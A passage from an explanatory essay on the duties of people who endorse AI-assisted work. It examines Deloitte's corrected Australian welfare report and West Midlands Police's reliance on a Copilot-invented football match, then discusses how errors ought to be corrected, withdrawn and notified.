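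Deloitte and the department then disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed. Deloitte told the finance department that it had advised its client of "the nature and cause of the errors". Rishniw replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to generative AI. She asked Deloitte to correct its statement and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. She added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The Australian Greens (2025) report that Deloitte repaid the instalment, which was less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract.

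Deloitte sent corrected documents on 26 September, after a review under its chief risk officer, and said that its findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, since they rested largely on an examination of the system. But if replacing a source never affects a conclusion, the conclusion did not depend much on that source. A reader who had trusted a recommendation because of Carney's article no longer had that reason to trust it, even if the recommendation was sound.

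The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the corrected report on 3 October. An earlier version of its web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". According to the news site Region, a fuller notice inside the report admitted errors in the summary of the court case. Neither notice mentioned AI as the cause. According to the current version of the page, the department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections". The page does not describe those corrections. Someone who had downloaded the July version would have learned of the corrections only by returning to the website or following the news.

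Welfare recipients and their advocates would have little chance of suing if they had relied on the report. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), the shorter document that accompanied it, told everyone except the Australian government not to rely on it and disclaimed any duty of care to them. The government, as the client, could ask for its money back, but members of the public who read the report had no comparable remedy.

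### A football match that never took place

The Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 5 September, an intelligence manager at West Midlands Police asked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, when the club had last played in the UK. Copilot gave a November 2023 match against West Ham United that never took place.

According to Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, the manager emailed the result the same day to the "silver" commander, who was in charge of tactical planning. The commander put it in his plan, and the manager briefed senior officers on it at a meeting on 17 September. The claim then appeared in a written report for the city's safety advisory group, which advises the council on public events. The force approved that report at its most senior level. By then several people had passed the claim on, apparently without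 checking it against a list of West Ham's past matches.

The invented match did not by itself cause the ban on Maccabi supporters. On 16 October, eight days before the written report, the advisory group had already advised the club to give them no tickets. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reviewed recordings of the meetings and found that the spoken briefing that day did not include the match. The IOPC (2026), which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, describes the later report as underpinning the ban. Both accounts can be partly right, because the group's chair intended to use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban stayed in place.

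Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, lists eight inaccuracies in the report and traces only one of them, the match, to Copilot. Others exaggerated the disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. The report described Maccabi supporters throwing members of the public into a river, but Dutch police said that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also said that 5,000 officers were deployed, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) attributes more to AI, citing confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query.

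However much Copilot contributed, the force failed to check claims from people as well as from software. Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, which should have validated it, and that the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report. He also concluded that the force had confirmation bias, which would make officers less likely to question a false claim that fitted what they already believed. The advisory group was a further check, but the Home Affairs Committee found that it failed to challenge the police. The group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for a justification afterwards.

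Correction was slow. On 1 December, Guildford told MPs that the match had come from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January he told them that his force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. Three days later he learned that Copilot had been used, and on 12 January he wrote to correct his evidence, 129 days after the search and more than two months after the match. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". MPs had asked him directly about AI in December, and some people in the force knew by 6 January that it had been used.

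The correction reached MPs and the public too late for the advisory group to reconsider or for any supporter to buy a ticket. In August 2026, the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and the staff member alleged to have sourced inaccurate information from AI. It has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer. One reassuring aspect is that the investigation also covers those who compiled and oversaw the report, so the most junior person is not the only one in the moral crumple zone.

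### Answering, correcting, withdrawing and notifying

Both institutions learned of their errors from outsiders, so an endorser's most basic continuing duty is to give people a way to challenge the output and to investigate what they report. If a buyer emails the engineer to ask about the drain, he should check his inspection notes before replying that he stands by the figure. Deloitte investigated within days, whereas Guildford twice gave MPs an answer that he could have corrected by checking his own force's records.

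When an error turns up, the endorser has to decide how far to look for others. The lawyers in the *Lacey* case removed the two citations the judge had asked about and left other errors in the brief. An invented citation is evidence that the process that produced it is unreliable, so the endorser should recheck everything that went through the same process. If the engineer finds that the AI ignored a blocked drain at one site, he should recheck the other reports from that system that he signed.

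Correcting a report can be enough if the endorser can replace the wrong claim with one he has checked. If he knows only that the old figure is unreliable, he should withdraw it immediately rather than wait for a new one. Jing recommends "delayed closure", which means postponing the point at which a conclusion can no longer be revised or withdrawn. Readers should be able to return to the original materials and judgment and find someone who bears responsibility. Jing concedes that this does not guarantee the truth, though it makes errors easier to discover and correct. Delayed closure also gives a house buyer limited protection, because her purchase becomes hard to reverse on the day she completes it, even if the engineer can still revise his report.

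The duty endorsers most easily neglect is telling the people who relied on them about the error. Auditors have a useful rule for this. Under US auditing standards, an auditor who learns that facts existing at the date of her report would have changed it must ask the client to tell those who are relying on it. If the client refuses, she must generally tell regulators, and anyone she knows is relying on the report, that it should no longer be relied on. She does not have to keep searching for errors indefinitely. An engineer could follow the same rule if he had a list of the forty buyers. He should contact them himself, because a developer who still has houses to sell may not want to disclose the error.

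A useful correction notice would state which version is wrong, what the error was, how it arose and which decisions it might affect. For example, it might read: "The report of 4 March gave a yearly flood risk of 1 in 200. The drain under the road is blocked, and the risk may be as high as 1 in 50. Do not sleep in the basement until the council has cleared it." A buyer who has already moved in can still act on that notice, but she couldn't tell whether to worry from a web page that mentions "identified corrections".

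Endorsers have reasons to keep quiet about errors. A notice may prompt a lawsuit, and many liability insurers forbid their customers to admit fault without permission. But the engineer can usually describe the problem with the drain without admitting that he was careless. Lawmakers can also reward early correction. Under Rule 11, a party who wants the court to punish an opponent must first serve the motion on that opponent and wait 21 days. If the opponent withdraws or corrects the filing in that time, the party cannot file the motion, though the judge may still act on her own initiative. US lawyers must in any case correct a false statement of law or material fact they have made to a court. If engineers had a similar grace period, they might report more blocked drains before they caused damage.
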